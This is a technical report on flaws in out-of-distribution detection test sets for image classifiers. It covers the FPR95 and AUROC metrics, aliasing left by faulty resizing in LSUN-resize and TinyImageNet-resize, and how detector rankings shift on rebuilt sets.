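# Artefacts in out-of-distribution test sets: resizing traces, adversarial selection and label noise

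## How an out-of-distribution test set is used to score a detector

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of picking out inputs for which a trained model has no right answer. The task arises in image classification because a classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, can only answer with one of those ten names. Given a picture of an apple, it still outputs one of the ten, and its confidence need not be low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a confidence of 91%.

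An image is *in-distribution* (ID) if it shows at least one of the classes the classifier learned to recognise. It is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it shows none of them, not even in the background. The condition about the background comes from *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which points out that the usual way of grading detectors already depends on it. An *OOD detector* is a classifier combined with a rule that gives each image a score, higher for images judged ID.

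Researchers score a detector by running it on images they already know to be in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). The ID images come from the classification dataset's own test set. OOD images are harder to get, because no one can draw a fair sample of everything that is not, for example, an airplane, a bird or a truck. Researchers therefore took datasets built for other purposes and labelled them OOD, a practice that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits to Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. Many of the problems with these test sets come from this reuse.

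### From a score to a decision

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest of these probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), is the simplest detector score. The detector accepts an image $x$ as ID if its score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$, and rejects it as OOD otherwise.

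The threshold is usually set so that 95% of ID images pass. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that setting it requires only ID data. This matters because whoever deploys a detector rarely knows what unfamiliar images it will receive. The OOD images are used afterwards to measure how many of them also pass.

Two metrics summarise a detector's performance. *FPR95*, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

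A toy set with ten images on each side shows how to compute both.

| Images | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.71, 0.55 |
| OOD | 0.92, 0.83, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41, 0.38, 0.35, 0.30 |

No threshold accepts exactly 95% of ten ID images, so the threshold is set at the lowest ID score, 0.55, to accept all ten. Four OOD images score above that (0.92, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.66), so FPR95 is 4/10, or 40%. A real test set is large enough for the threshold to be closer to 95%. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, for example, the detector can reject the 500 with the lowest scores.

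For AUROC, compare every ID image with every OOD image, 100 pairs in all, and count the pairs in which the ID image scores higher. Five ID images beat the OOD image at 0.92, seven beat the one at 0.83, eight beat the one at 0.74 and nine beat the one at 0.66. All ten beat each of the remaining six. The count is 5 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 60 = 89, so AUROC is 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

The same change can affect the two measures differently. If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 0.70 instead of 0.55, FPR95 would drop to 30%, while AUROC would rise only slightly, to 0.90. FPR95 depends on where the lowest ID scores fall relative to the highest OOD scores, so a few images in that range can change it substantially.

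This report treats ID images as the positive class, but not all papers do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared benchmark for OOD detectors, counts OOD images as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same if the two classes are swapped and the sign of every score is reversed. FPR95 does change. To catch at least 95% of the OOD images in the toy set, a detector has to reject every image with a score up to 0.92, including five of the ten ID images. The false positive rate is then 50%, compared with 40% under the convention used here.

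A harmless variant of FPR95 is "TNR at 95% TPR", the share of OOD images correctly rejected at the usual threshold. It equals 100% minus FPR95, so it is 60% for the toy set. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) reported their results this way in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. With CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, as ID data and scenes from the LSUN dataset as OOD data, they raised TNR at 95% TPR from 45.6% to 90.9%, which means FPR95 fell from 54.4% to 9.1%.

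### Six ways to compute the score

MSP is the standard baseline, and most later scores are attempts to beat it without retraining the classifier.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and slightly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the top probability. This change tends to raise the top probability more for ID images than for OOD ones. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) replaced the top probability with the energy score, $\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$, where $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ (strictly, this is the negative of the energy, so that ID images score higher). In one example from that paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0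 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. *TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy score as a component, computing it after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data.

The Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ViM scores use the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits.

- The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues treats the training features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with centre $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and takes the distance to the closest centre with a minus sign: $\max_c -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$ for an image with features $z$.
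- The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues drops the Gaussian assumption, scales all features to length one and takes minus the distance from the test image to its $k$-th closest training image, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.
- ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combines the energy score with a penalty for the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary.

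Wang and colleagues define their score to be higher for OOD images, so its sign has to be flipped to fit the convention here.

Which of these scores is best depends heavily on the test set. Sun and colleagues compared several on one CIFAR-10 classifier in 2022. Against SVHN, a set of house-number digits, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 9.2% and the energy score 54.4%. Against Places365, a set of scene photographs, the order reversed, with 83.5% for Mahalanobis and 42.8% for energy. Averaged over five test sets, the two were almost equal, at 37.9% and 38.0%. Because the choice of test sets can change which method ranks higher, a fault in a single set can decide a ranking.

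A detector's FPR95 also depends on the ID data. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained the same kind of network on random selections of classes from ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and used MSP as the detector. Average FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with all 1,000. An FPR95 therefore means little unless it is quoted with both the ID data and the OOD set.

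Some researchers also tune their detectors on OOD images before the test. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose ODIN's two settings, and Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images to decide how much weight to give each layer of the network. Zhang and colleagues criticise tuning on the test data as overoptimistic and supply separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. A faulty test set makes the problem worse, because tuning on images from the same source can fit the detector to the fault.

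### The standard test sets

For CIFAR classifiers, Liang and colleagues took scene photographs from LSUN and object photographs from Tiny ImageNet and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, which gave LSUN-resize and TinyImageNet-resize. (They also cut small patches from the same photographs to make "crop" versions.)

For ImageNet-1K, the difficulty is finding images that belong to none of its classes. Huang and Li went through the class names in larger datasets, kept the classes they judged absent from ImageNet-1K and sampled images from those. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-O from a larger version of ImageNet with the 1,000 known classes removed, keeping images that one network confidently misclassified. Wang and colleagues argued that class names are too coarse a filter, so they built OpenImage-O by checking each image. At least two labellers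 compared each photograph with the ten ImageNet-1K classes that a classifier ranked most likely, and the dataset includes only images they agreed were OOD. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which selects new ImageNet classes by their distance from the known ones in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. The "hard" half of the benchmark contains the closer classes.

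| Test set | Source and content | Images | ID data | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-resize | LSUN test set, 10 kinds of scene, shrunk to 32×32 | 10,000 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Liang and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet-resize | Tiny ImageNet test set, 200 object classes, shrunk to 32×32 | 10,000 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Liang and colleagues |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | Whole test split | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Lee and colleagues |
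| Textures | Pictures showing one of 47 patterns | 5,640 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K | Huang and Li |
| Places | 50 scene categories from Places365 | 9,822 | ImageNet-1K | Bitterwolf and colleagues |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant classes from iNaturalist | 10,000 | ImageNet-1K | Huang and Li |
| Species | 1,316 species from iNaturalist | 700,000 | ImageNet-21K, later ImageNet-1K | Bitterwolf and colleagues |
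| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-22K without the ImageNet-1K classes | 2,000 | ImageNet-1K | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| OpenImage-O | Flickr photographs from the OpenImages test set | 17,632 | ImageNet-1K | Wang and colleagues |
| SSB | ImageNet-21K classes, in an easy and a hard half | 49,000 in the hard half | ImageNet-1K | Zhang and colleagues |

Test sets with the same name can contain different images. Wang and colleagues use a Textures set of 5,160 images, with four patterns removed. Huang and Li describe drawing 10,000 images for Places, more than the 9,822 in the table, while CIFAR studies use other selections from Places365. SSB has a part that tests fine distinctions between kinds of birds, aircraft and cars, which papers such as *SphOR* (2025) use with classifiers trained on those subjects. Before comparing two published results, it is worth checking that they come from the same files.

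### What a valid test set requires

A test set must meet two conditions for its scores to be valid. First, no OOD image may show an ID class. A photograph labelled "sky" breaks this condition if it shows a plane and planes are an ID class. Second, the OOD images may differ from the ID images only in content. If one set is blurrier or was processed with different software, a detector can tell the two sets apart without using what the pictures show. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this concern about earlier test sets, some of which could be distinguished by local pixel statistics alone.

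The second condition depends on a distinction that *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) makes between two kinds of change. *Semantic shift* is a change in what the image shows, such as a new class. *Covariate shift* is a change in the image's appearance or processing that leaves its class the same. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry dog is still a dog, so it is still ID for a classifier whose classes include dogs. Their benchmark includes a "full-spectrum" test that deliberately counts such altered images as ID, so a detector gains nothing by rejecting images just because they look unusual. When covariate shift affects only the OOD side, a detector may score well by detecting a new camera or file format rather than a new class.

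Wrong labels in a test set also differ in effect from wrong labels in training data. Wrong training labels can make the detector worse, and a sound test will measure the damage. An ID image labelled as OOD in the test set doesn't change the detector, but it means the detector is scored against a wrong label. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied wrong training labels in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They trained 396 classifiers, most of them on data with wrong class labels (up to about 40% of the labels), and ran 20 detectors on each, always using correct labels for the evaluation.

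The standard sets have three faults, which do not all bias scores in the same direction. Resizing traces, the pixel patterns left by a faulty shrinking procedure, tend to lower FPR95 and raise AUROC because they let a detector reject OOD images regardless of content. Adversarial selection, which means choosing images because a particular model gets them wrong, raises FPR95 and lowers AUROC, especially for detectors that rely on that model's confidence. ID contamination, where a set labelled OOD contains ID images, usually makes a good detector look worse than it is because every ID image it correctly accepts counts as a mistake.

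## Checking small-image test sets for resizing traces

CIFAR photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink almost any other photograph before giving it to a CIFAR classifier. Shrinking a photograph badly leaves noise unrelated to its content. LSUN-resize and TinyImageNet-resize both contain this noise.

### Where the resized sets came from

Liang and colleagues made both sets for the ODIN paper and also shrank all 8,925 images of iSUN, another collection of scenes. They call the operation "downsampling" and do not name the software or method.

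They also put most of the finished images online, and other groups reused them. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) tested on the same sets and linked to the ODIN project's GitHub page for the files. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) tested on resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images and also trained on the unlabelled test images, which could let the network learn the noise before evaluation. The sets also appear in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison of detectors across datasets.

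Recent papers still test on resized LSUN images. *LoD* (2025) reports results on LSUN-Resize, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses resized LSUN and iSUN. In *LoD*, Outlier Exposure, a method that trains on extra OOD images, has an FPR95 of 0.33% on LSUN-Resize and 23.47% on Places, although both sets consist of scene photographs. A gap like this should prompt a check for resizing traces. Resizing noise could explain it, but ID objects in the Places photographs would also widen the gap.

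Descriptions of these sets do not always agree. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* lists around 6,000 images for iSUN, while the ODIN paper lists 8,925. The Python library `detectors` downloads LSUN-resize as `LSUN_resize.tar.gz` and expects the MD5 checksum `278b7b31c8cb7e804a1465a8ce03a2dc`, so anyone with an archive of that name can check whether it is the same file.

### How shrinking creates noise

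The LSUN project stores its photographs with the shorter side at 256 pixels. Shrinking that side to 32 pixels is an eightfold reduction, so each pixel of the small image replaces an 8×8 block, or 64 pixels, of the large one. The crudest method, usually listed in image software as "nearest", copies one of the 64 and discards the rest.

When software shrinks a photograph by copying single pixels and discarding the rest, detail too fine for the small image reappears as coarser detail that the photograph never contained. This is called *aliasing*. Suppose a photograph contains vertical stripes that repeat every nine pixels, and the software copies every eighth pixel. Each copy lands one pixel earlier in the pattern than the one before, so the small image also shows stripes that repeat every nine pixels. At the original scale, those stripes would repeat every 72 pixels, a pattern the photograph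 doesn't contain.

The remedy is to blur the image before picking pixels. Averaging each run of eight pixels cuts the contrast of these stripes to an eighth of its original value, because eight pixels cover almost a full cycle and the light and dark parts nearly cancel.

Most fine detail in a photograph is less regular than stripes and turns into speckle. We can estimate how much speckle to expect with a simple model in which each pixel of the large image is a slowly changing brightness plus an independent random error $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Two neighbouring pixels of the small image have almost the same underlying brightness, so they differ mainly because of the errors.

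If the software copied every eighth pixel, each small pixel carries one original error, and the expected squared difference is

$$E[(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)^2] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2.$$

If it averaged 8×8 blocks, each small pixel carries the mean of 64 independent errors, which has variance $\sigma^2/64$. The expected squared difference is then

$$E[(\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_2)^2] = \frac{2\sigma^2}{64} = \frac{\sigma^2}{32}.$$

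With $\sigma = 8$ on the 0–255 brightness scale, the values are 128 for copying and 2 for averaging. The gap will be smaller in real photographs, because nearby pixels tend to vary together, so averaging removes less of the variation.

Choosing bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos resizing instead of "nearest" does not guarantee smoothing. These methods take weighted averages of nearby pixels, but the area they average has to grow with the reduction factor. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) compares the resizing functions of common software libraries. When a picture of a circle was shrunk eightfold, the Python library Pillow (PIL) widened its filters to match. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, with the default settings of the time, kept the filter width fixed and gave results close to plain pixel copying. In the noise model above, a fixed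 bilinear filter centred between pixels averages only four pixels, so it leaves $2\sigma^2/4 = \sigma^2/2$, sixteen times as much as a proper block average.

They also measured how much this changes a whole collection of images. They shrank face photographs from 1024 to 299 pixels with several functions and used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare each result with Pillow's bicubic version of the same photographs. FID compares two collections through the features of a neural network and is 0 when those features have the same mean and covariance.

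| Resizing function | FID from Pillow bicubic, same photographs |
|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 |
| Nearest | 7.43 |

For comparison, faces generated by the image generator StyleGAN2 had an FID of 2.98 from real faces. By this measure, bad resizing moved real photographs further from properly resized copies of the same photographs than the generated faces were from real ones. The reduction here was only about 3.4-fold, and the same study found that fixed-width filters do more damage as the reduction factor increases.

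### What is known about the fault

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) reports that the released LSUN-resize and TinyImageNet-resize images contain artificial noise. It blames an "incorrect resizing procedure" in one place and "broken image operations" in another, but neither phrase identifies the operation. It also cites an earlier Twitter post from Jaakko Lehtinen's account. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) is no more specific about LSUN-resize, but adds that Tiny ImageNet itself contains downsampled images with artificial noise. Some of the noise in TinyImageNet-resize may therefore predate the ODIN paper. A clean test set would need to be made from full-size ImageNet photographs, because even careful resizing of Tiny ImageNet would start from damaged images.

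Two later papers name different resizing methods. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, write that researchers typically shrink images with "nearest", and they judge a version of LSUN made that way to be the most similar to LSUN-resize. According to *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), earlier work often used linear interpolation, which caused severe aliasing and made the images easy to detect. That paper switched to Lanczos.

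These accounts are hard to tell apart because a bilinear filter of fixed width leaves much the same kind of noise as "nearest", as the library comparison by Parmar and colleagues shows. Aliasing is the likely fault, but the exact operation used to make the released files is unconfirmed. Shrinking the original LSUN test photographs with each candidate function and comparing the results with the released images pixel by pixel could identify it.

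### A test that needs no neural network

Tack and colleagues showed how easily the noise gives the images away. Their test uses only *total variation*, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ:

1. For each image $x$, take every pair of neighbouring pixels, square the difference between their values and add up the squares: $\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} (x^{(i)} - x^{(j)})^2$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs.
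2. Average the total variation over the $M$ images of the ID training set.
3. Score each test image by its distance from that average: $s_{\mathrm{smooth}}(x) = \left|\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$.
4. Calculate the AUROC between the ID test images and the OOD images. A large $s_{\mathrm{smooth}}$ marks an image as unusual, so put a minus sign in front of it to make ID images score higher.

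For example, a row of four pixels with the values 100, 102, 104 and 106 has a total variation of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A noisy row with the values 100, 110, 96 and 108 has 100 + 196 + 144 = 440. If the training average were 60, the two rows would get scores of 48 and 380.

A 32×32 image has 2 × 32 × 31 = 1,984 horizontal and vertical pairs of neighbouring pixels per colour channel. Under the noise model with $\sigma = 8$, copying every eighth pixel adds about 254,000 to the expected total variation of each channel, while averaging blocks adds about 4,000.

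The next table gives the AUROC of the smoothness score with CIFAR-10 as ID data. It also gives the AUROC of MSP on an ordinary ResNet-18 CIFAR-10 classifier, from the same paper.

| OOD set | Smoothness score | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN-resize | 0.9570 | 0.907 |
| TinyImageNet-resize | 0.9053 | 0.883 |
| SVHN | 0.8588 | 0.886 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 0.6617 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5214 | 0.858 |

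On both resized sets, a smoothness score, the sum of squared pixel differences, beat a trained classifier. On LSUN-resize it also slightly beat the AUROC of 0.954 that Liang and colleagues reported for ODIN with one of their two networks (the other reached 0.992). On CIFAR-100 the smoothness score was close to chance, so the classifier's AUROC of 0.858 there must come from something else in the images.

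The test proves that a set can be separated from the ID images without recognising anything in them, but not that faulty resizing is the reason. SVHN scores 0.8588, and its pictures are close-up crops of house numbers, which *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* classes as less complex than LSUN or Tiny ImageNet images. Large plain areas would put their total variation well below the CIFAR-10 average, and the formula takes an absolute value, so an unusually smooth image counts as much as an unusually noisy one. The blends also differ from CIFAR-10 without any resizing, since mixing two pictures weakens the edges of both.

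It therefore helps to check the sign of the difference before taking the absolute value, because aliasing raises total variation, while blur and plain content lower it. If a set's total variation is too high, the next step is to shrink the original photographs again with a function that smooths properly and repeat the test. For the two resized sets, the smoothness score was clearly detecting resizing traces, because it fell to around chance on versions that Tack and colleagues made with a working resize function.

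An AUROC near 0.5 does not rule out artefacts. Total variation is a single number, and plain pictures with added noise can have about the same total variation as the average training image. A set of such pictures would pass the test even though a neural network could detect the noise.

### Whether a detector reacts to the noise

A high smoothness AUROC also does not show whether a particular detector uses the cue. Testing this requires changing the resizing while keeping the photographs the same. Anirudh and Thiagarajan shrank 10,000 LSUN test images in four ways with Pillow and ran detectors built on a ResNet-34 on them. They tested MSP, the energy score, Gram matrices (which detect unusual correlations among a network's internal features) and their own AMP (which scales the logits by an estimate of the network's uncertainty). The table shows FPR95 in percent.

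| ID data | Detector | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 69.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 38.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
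| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Gram matrices reach an FPR95 of 1.8% on images resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation. When the same photographs are properly smoothed, Gram matrices miss almost half of them and do about as badly as MSP, whose own FPR95 changes by only 4 to 6 points. Gram matrices rank first on the aliased images but third or last on the smoothed ones, so aliasing changes the ranking as well as the scores. With CIFAR-100, all four detectors do better on the aliased images, by 11 to 39 points.

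The choice among the three smoothing filters makes far less difference, at most 4 points in any row. Bicubic versus Lanczos is therefore a minor concern, provided the software widens the filter.

Work outside OOD detection also suggests that networks can pick up resizing traces. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) trained three networks to tell which of three large web collections a photograph came from, after resizing every photograph to 224×224 pixels. The networks were right 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then generated 1,000 textures without objects at 100×100 pixels, a common size in the DataComp collection. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640×640, a typical size in the CC collection, each network assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

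Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks still used resolution even though their training included the common augmentations of random blur, colour changes and cropping. But these networks were trained to tell collections apart, and a CIFAR classifier is not. The result makes it plausible that a detector picks up resizing traces, but only a test like the one with the four LSUN versions can show whether a given detector does.

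### Other checks

Enlarging small ID images to match large OOD images also leaves a trace, because the enlarged images are blurry and the blur separates the two sets. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites an experiment by Heng and colleagues with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.999 when they enlarged the lower-resolution images and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. A check of any pair of datasets should therefore start by recording the original image sizes in each and how the images were resized to match.

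Test sets should also be checked for traces of file compression. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels and discards some fine detail. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel face photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, Pillow's default, and compared them with uncompressed copies. The two versions looked the same, but the FID between them was about 21, seven times the StyleGAN2 figure above. The effect was stronger for smaller images. Even quality 100 loses some information, so a set of 32×32 images saved as JPEGs is suspect whatever the quality setting. The LSUN photographs are JPEGs of quality 75 even before resizing. Shrinking them by averaging 8×8 blocks should remove most traces of that compression, but shrinking them by copying single pixels keeps the traces.

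One can measure how much a detector reacts to compression by saving the CIFAR-10 test images again as JPEGs and calculating the AUROC between the originals and the copies. Both sets have the same content, so a detector that ignores compression will get 0.5. The same control works for resizing, using two copies of the LSUN photographs shrunk by different functions.

Frequency spectra can show what kind of trace is present. Total variation is in effect a weighted sum over an image's spatial frequencies, with the highest frequencies weighted most. Plotting the average strength of each frequency for the ID and OOD images gives more information than that single sum. Independent pixel noise raises the curve at high frequencies, and blur lowers it there. As with SVHN, though, a difference between the curves may come from what the images show.

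When the original photographs are no longer available, one option is to blur both sets in the same way and score the detector again. Saleknia and Sabokrou did this with their web collections by shrinking every image to 112×112 and enlarging it to 224×224. Accuracy fell from between 84% and 87% to between 68% and 72%, which suggests that the networks had relied partly on fine resizing traces. However, blurring also removes real detail. The same procedure would shrink a CIFAR image to 16×16 pixels, where many objects are hard to recognise, so a worse score could be due to the loss of that detail rather than the removal of resizing traces.

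## Rebuilding the small-image sets and scoring detectors again

If the original photographs still exist, shrinking them again correctly is a better remedy than blurring both sets. Tack and colleagues did this in 2020 and released two rebuilt sets, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), with 10,000 images each.

### The recipe

For LSUN (FIX), they drew 1,000 random photographs from each of the ten scene classes in LSUN's training set. For ImageNet (FIX), they drew 10,000 from the training set of ImageNet-30, a selection of 30 ImageNet classes, after dropping four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10: airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner. (A parking meter is not a CIFAR-10 class, but photographs of one often include parked cars.)

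They shrank everything with `torchvision.transforms.Resize()` from PyTorch's image library. When this function receives a Pillow image, it uses Pillow's resizing, which widens its filters to smooth the image. When it receives a PyTorch tensor, older versions skip the smoothing unless the user turns on the `antialias` option. PyTorch's own resizing function was one of those that failed to smooth in the library comparison by Parmar and colleagues. Anyone repeating the recipe should therefore load the photographs with Pillow and run the smoothness test on the result.

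On the rebuilt sets, the AUROC of the smoothness score falls from 0.957 to 0.441 for LSUN and from 0.905 to 0.528 for ImageNet. The LSUN value is below 0.5, so the LSUN (FIX) images tend to be slightly closer to the CIFAR-10 training average than the CIFAR-10 test images are.

### How the scores changed

Tack and colleagues tested two groups of detectors on the old and new sets. The first group uses no class labels. Rotation prediction trains a network to tell how far a photograph has been turned, on the assumption that it will be less accurate on unfamiliar images. A variant also predicts shifts, and GOAD is a related method. Their own method, CSI, trains a network to match altered copies of the same photograph and to separate them from other photographs and from rotated copies. The second group uses class labels and scores images by MSP. It consists of an ordinary classifier, SupCLR (which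 trains the network to give photographs of the same class similar features) and a version of CSI that uses labels. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Detector | Labels | LSUN-resize | LSUN (FIX) | TinyImageNet-resize | ImageNet (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | No | 0.892 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.832 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | No | 0.928 | 0.816 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
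| GOAD | No | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.918 | 0.833 |
| CSI | No | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.933 |
| Ordinary classifier | Yes | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| SupCLR | Yes | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.905 |
| CSI with labels | Yes | 0.963 | 0.921 | 0.962 | 0.924 |

Every score falls, but by very different amounts. On LSUN, AUROC falls by 0.115 for rotation prediction and by only 0.032 for the ordinary classifier. Differences in AUROC look small near 1, but subtracting each value from 1 makes them easier to compare, because it gives the share of ID–OOD pairs that a detector puts in the wrong order. That share nearly quadruples for CSI without labels, from 2.5% to 9.7%, and rises by about a third for the ordinary classifier, from 9.3% to 12.5%.

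The order within each group stays the same on LSUN, but the order between the groups changes. Both rotation methods and GOAD beat the ordinary classifier on TinyImageNet-resize, but all three lose to it on ImageNet (FIX). A researcher would rank the label-free methods the same way on either version but reach opposite conclusions about whether labels help.

Kim, Lee and Chung (2022), in *What Matters for Out-of-Distribution Detectors using Pre-trained CNN?*, ran a similar test with four detectors on a single CIFAR-10 classifier, so training differences play no part. (They call ImageNet (FIX) "TinyImageNet FIX".)

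| Detector | AUROC, LSUN-resize | AUROC, LSUN (FIX) | FPR95, LSUN-resize | FPR95, LSUN (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9364 | 0.9024 | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| ODIN | 0.9535 | 0.9020 | 18.0% | 41.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9963 | 0.8791 | 1.4% | 59.1% |
| Gram matrices | 0.9985 | 0.8464 | 4.7% | 67.2% |

By AUROC, the order of the four detectors reverses completely, although MSP's lead over ODIN on LSUN (FIX) is too small to matter. The Mahalanobis score goes from missing one OOD image in 70 to missing more than half. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, its AUROC falls from 0.986 to 0.677. (The paper's prose gives 0.706 for this, which is the TinyImageNet FIX value in its table.)

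A likely reason is that the Mahalanobis and Gram detectors combine measurements from many network layers, including early layers that respond to fine pixel patterns. The Mahalanobis detector's layer weights are also fitted to OOD images, so they can be higher for the layers that pick up the noise.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Kim, Lee and Chung trained a classifier on only 500 images per CIFAR-10 class, a tenth of the usual number. MSP had an AUROC of 0.781 on both versions of LSUN. The Mahalanobis score, which is computed from the classifier's features, separated LSUN-resize from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.971. On the cleanly resized LSUN (FIX), it was close to random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.523 and an FPR95 of 94.9%.

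Some detectors score almost the same on the rebuilt sets. Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, sort the CIFAR-10 training images into ten clusters without using labels, then fine-tune a pre-trained network to predict the clusters. They score a test image by its distance from the nearest training image. With a ResNet-152, AUROC is 0.954 on LSUN-resize and 0.957 on the rebuilt set, LSUN (FIX). With the smaller ResNet-18 it falls from 0.986 to 0.943, so the ranking of the two networks reverses. Features from SCAN, the clustering method they use, also do well without any pre-trained network. Their AUROC goes from 0.924 to 0.921, which is below CSI's on the old set but above it on the new one.

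### How much of the drop comes from resizing

The rebuilt sets differ from the old ones in more than their resizing. LSUN-resize comes from LSUN's test photographs, while LSUN (FIX) comes from its training photographs. The ImageNet set changes more, from 200 classes to 26. Those 26 exclude the cats and dogs found in Tiny ImageNet, which should make the new set easier for a good detector. Resizing may therefore have affected the scores more than the table shows.

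Anirudh and Thiagarajan avoid this problem by using four versions of the same LSUN photographs. Their AUROC results follow, with the range across bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos resizing under "smoothed".

| Detector | CIFAR-10, nearest | CIFAR-10, smoothed | CIFAR-100, nearest | CIFAR-100, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.940 | 0.916–0.924 | 0.838 | 0.796–0.805 |
| Energy | 0.984 | 0.929–0.938 | 0.893 | 0.749–0.768 |
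| Gram matrices | 0.992 | 0.906–0.913 | 0.944 | 0.790–0.815 |
| AMP | 0.984 | 0.972–0.974 | 0.905 | 0.812–0.827 |

(The energy score's 0.984 may be a misprint. Its FPR95 on the same images was 28.6%, so 28.6% of the OOD images each outscored at least 5% of the ID images. That alone caps AUROC at 0.986.)

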